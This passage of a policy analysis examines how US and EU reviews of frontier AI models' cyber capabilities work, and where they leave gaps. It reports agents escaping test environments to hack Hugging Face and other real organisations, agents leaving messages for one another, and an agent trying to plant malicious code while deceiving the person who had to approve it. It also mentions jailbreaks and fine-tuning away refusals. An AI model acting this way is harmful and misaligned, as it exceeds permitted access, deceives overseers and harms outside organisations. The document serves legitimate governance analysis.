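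The JRC and ENISA will adapt existing cyber ranges where possible, and companies can contribute theirs. This is sensible because a new range can take months to build. The Commission says the platform is not for checking whether general-purpose models comply with the AI Act.

Better access won't help much if organisations can't fix the flaws the models find. In an ENISA survey reported by Help Net Security, 45% of companies that manage IT systems for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, and 43% had run no cybersecurity assessment in a year. A three-month delay would use up at least half the estimated time before open-weight models catch up. The Action Plan addresses this with guidance on which flaws to fix first and a pilot campaign to match open-source projects with sponsors who can provide staff or AI tools.

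### Does Europe depend on American goodwill?

No EU law requires Anthropic to give ENISA or a Spanish power company a version of Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. The European Commission concedes that defensive access to the best models often depends on "non-transparent, foreign-led processes", and its main remedy is a voluntary blueprint.

As applied to supervision, the claim was fair before August but is much weaker now that the Commission can demand access to a model. This power may have improved cooperation, since ENISA got Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the Commission gained it. But the Commission hasn't said whether legal pressure contributed, and ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1.

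The Commission couldn't easily use this power to fill gaps in ENISA's access either. If it demanded access to a model so that ENISA could scan European software with a better tool, the demand would be hard to justify as a compliance check or an investigation of systemic risk.

A conflict with the US government would be more serious. The Commission might order an evaluation of an American model, and the Commerce Department might then restrict that model as it restricted Fable 5 in June. The developer could face US criminal penalties for letting European testers use the model, even in San Francisco, or an EU fine for refusing. Most developers would probably obey the US order and contest the fine. The Commission's strongest sanction, removing the model from the EU market, would achieve little because the US order would already have cut off European users.

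Under the Action Plan, the blueprint is supposed to include contingency measures in case a company or a foreign government withdraws access, and the Commission will explore buying access jointly with member states. A large joint contract might lead a company to treat European customers better, but it wouldn't override an export control.

Open-weight models are a more dependable fallback, because nobody can switch off a copy that ENISA or the JRC runs on its own computers. That makes the tests of Mistral and Chinese models valuable. European defenders could use these models to keep working through another episode like the one in June, though they would be months behind the best American models. The tests wouldn't help the AI Office supervise a closed American model, since testing Kimi K3 can't show what GPT-6 Astra would do.

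## What do these reviews miss?

US and EU reviews focus on a developer's newest model around the time it goes on sale, but in 2026 several models broke into real organisations' systems while developers were still testing them. Officials also have little control over models that anyone can download, developers abroad, and what people do with a model after its release.

### Break-ins during testing

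The most serious case was the break-in at Hugging Face in July. While OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills, the agents got out of the test environment, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model the company had never planned to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general sale that month, also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

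The agents were looking for answers to a test of 898 exercises. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another during the break-in.

OpenAI could have reacted sooner. Agents in a training run began leaving messages for one another on 12 May, and later that month an internal team saw some of these messages and some forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant these findings were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, published an independent 91-page analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them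 to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, so the analysis left out the eight weeks of earlier signs.

US officials were examining GPT-5.6 in June, while agents in OpenAI's research runs were already getting around its controls. No public evidence suggests that the officials also saw the research model.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had broken into three real organisations in six runs, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its outside evaluator had left them connected. In the worst case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact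 had not noticed the break-ins.

One of the three models, an internal research model, stopped once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic cautiously takes this as a hopeful sign about newer models, but warns that three incidents can't establish a trend. In UK AISI's simulations, however, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets far more often than its predecessor.

UK AISI had an incident of its own in late July. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and to deceive the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, so the agents had not escaped.

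Of the ten runs, nine were among the 43 with Mythos 5 and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs weren't independent, so the apparently large difference between the models may be misleading. One agent left public instructions that later agents found and used, so a single bad run could have led to several others.

A review just before release would have come too late to prevent these break-ins. A research model that its developer never plans to release might not get a review. In AISI's case, the government's own testing created the danger.

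Testing the finished product wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem either. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the break-in, and Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked what its models did. If so, the public version is least likely to behave this way. Harder tests may also increase the danger. OpenAI found that some agents took greater risks on exercises they couldn't solve, and AISI suspects the same. Yet evaluators have to keep making tests harder because models soon master the old ones.

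### Are models in internal use covered?

US rules barely cover models that developers use internally. The federal 30-day review begins only before a planned release to outside partners, and California receives summaries of large developers' own risk assessments but can't require them to hand over a model.

It is disputed whether the EU's AI Act applies to companies' internal use of their models. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Another exclusion covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls the question open, but argues that the Act probably covers much internal use.

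Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, a model counts as being on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which can include using it within the company. The recital exempts purely internal processes that don't affect people's rights, but according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Commission could therefore argue that the Act applied if a developer's staff in Dublin used an unreleased frontier model every day to write code. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the law.

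This is a reasonable argument for a model that staff use in their ordinary work, though a court might hesitate to base so much on a recital. It is much weaker for the research model in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was testing that model, and Apollo itself says the Act does not cover testing before deployment. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not apply to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI had not intended to test anything on Hugging Face. The Commission has a better case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was also selling.

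The Code of Practice goes further than the Act's text. Signatories promise to run quick tests during development and to report serious incidents. Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) adds that signatories' security measures must cover a model's entire life cycle. But the full risk assessment and the model report are tied to launch, so a model that never launches might never get either.

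Another weakness of the Code's reporting deadlines is that they start only when the developer becomes aware of an incident. Anthropic found its April break-in on 24 July. Even if the Code had clearly applied and Anthropic had reported the break-in within five days of finding it, officials would have heard about it roughly three months after it happened. Requiring developers to monitor dangerous tests as they run, as AISI has now decided to do, would probably prevent more harm of this kind than an earlier review.

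### Open weights can't be recalled

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can repair the safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, as UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. Review before release therefore matters more for an open-weight model.

Neither system guarantees a review before a model's weights are published. The White House has not disclosed whether its framework covers open-source models. In the EU, publishing the weights doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk, but the developer can deliver its report on the day of release, when people may already be downloading copies. The Commission could order the developer to stop distributing the model, but that wouldn't remove copies already downloaded. US lawmakers have proposed that developers should be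 able to suspend or shut down a model that poses a severe risk (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), but that wouldn't work on downloaded copies either.

In July, AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two leading Chinese open-weight models, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. It tested them on 70 short tasks and on cyber ranges, including "The Last Ones":

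| Open-weight model | Closest match on short tasks | Result on "The Last Ones" | Estimated cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

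The headline figure fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the range, DeepSeek's model did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the frontier, so it must have lagged the frontier there by more than seven months.

AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Most importantly, the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If the same lag applied, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November 2026. Kimi K3 showed some of that capability in July, when it finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that the leading US models averaged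 76.2% on the joint UK–US exploit test, more than twice Kimi K3's score.

Open models are also cheaper to run. A run of Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 on the range cost about $85, enough for about 70 runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The extra attempts help an attacker only if the model can sometimes succeed.

### Is a few months' warning worth having?

A sceptic could argue that reviewing closed models is futile if attackers only have to wait half a year for a comparable free one. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) warns that the narrowing gap could complicate regulators' work. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* predicts that advanced cyber capabilities will almost certainly become available worldwide. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this prediction, since it supports giving more customers access to its models, but the AISI figures support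 the prediction.

AISI says the gap gives defenders "preparation time" to find and fix flaws with the closed models before attackers have anything comparable. OpenAI is working with more than 35 technology and security services to put its models into their products and has started a pilot to train state and local defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls for a coalition of companies to provide tools, money and expertise to those who might otherwise miss out, such as open-source projects, small businesses and water utilities.

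Reviews can't keep these capabilities from attackers for long, as the sceptic says, but a delay can still prevent attacks. A 30-day review before launch would lengthen a window of 4 to 7 months by between a seventh and a quarter, provided that officials or trusted partners used the time to warn defenders and fix flaws.

However, much of the window can pass before anyone installs a patch. Someone first has to find and confirm the flaw and write the patch. ENISA's survey found that many companies that manage IT systems for others take over three months to install critical patches, so a four-month window could close before their customers were safe. Reviews also help less when their results stay secret. A hospital can read UK AISI's findings and upgrade its systems sooner, but it gets no such warning from a classified NSA result.

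### Developers abroad

Foreign developers can ignore the US review with few consequences. The White House framework reportedly covers only American companies, and a developer in Hangzhou would have little reason to give the NSA an unreleased model even if invited.

The EU has a stronger legal position because the duties it imposes apply to anyone who offers a model in the EU. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission has already sent information requests to several Chinese companies.

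The Commission might struggle to collect a fine from a developer that gives its weights away and has no European office or customers. It could send letters to the developer's representative but might find nothing to seize. Such a developer would also lose little if it were shut out of the EU market, whereas a company that sells subscriptions in France and Germany has revenue to protect.

A developer could try to avoid the duties by ruling out EU use in its licence. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, another company that then builds the model into a product for the EU market takes on the provider's duties. This closes the loophole, but it could leave a small European firm responsible for assessing a model whose training it knows little about.

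Most frontier developers, including the American ones, are based outside the EU. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". There is no public evidence that this has held back the AI Office. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants the new powers used early, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

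### Changes after release

A model's abilities can improve without any change to its weights, because people keep building better tools for it. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 stalled around the eleventh step. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. If planning was the problem, someone could write better agent software and get further with the same model, without a new release for officials to review.

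OpenAI says that in the Hugging Face case, its agents achieved far more by sharing discoveries and dividing up work than any of them could have alone. An evaluator who tested them one at a time could have underestimated what they could do together.

The EU's Code covers some of these changes. Signatories must revise a model report before its regular six-monthly update if, for example, new tools or further training materially change what the model can do. The US executive order describes only one period of access, before the first release to partners. A model that officials examined in June could get new tools in October without triggering another review under the order. CAISI's agreements allow testing after release, but no public document requires it. Neither system covers software that outsiders build for a model without telling its developer.

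Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, is a particular problem for models with open weights. AISI warns that anyone with the weights can often easily undo a model's trained refusals. Someone who publishes the altered model usually doesn't take on a provider's duties in the EU, because removing safeguards takes so little computing power. Under the Code, the original developer should make its safeguards resist such changes, but AISI's tests suggest that this is hard.

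New jailbreaks can also make a safeguard test out of date. UK AISI examined GPT-5.5's safeguards as well as its hacking ability, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But such tests can't rule out methods nobody has tried yet, as the Fable 5 jailbreak showed. The EU's Code at least gives outside evaluators continued access after launch, which the US order doesn't.

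Finally, attackers may not need a frontier model. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, as saying that "even capable mid-tier systems" can give criminals a real advantage. But according to press reports, the White House framework exempts cheaper AI software. The US state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer may be able to stay below that threshold by distilling a larger model.

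The EU can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as having systemic risk, but the test compares it with the most advanced models at the time. If such a model had matched Mythos Preview in April 2026, there would have been a strong case for designating it. By 2028, the same model might not qualify if frontier models had moved far ahead, although it could attack an unpatched network just as well as before. Giving it lower priority makes sense for software that has since been patched, but many hospitals and factories run old systems that may never get a patch.
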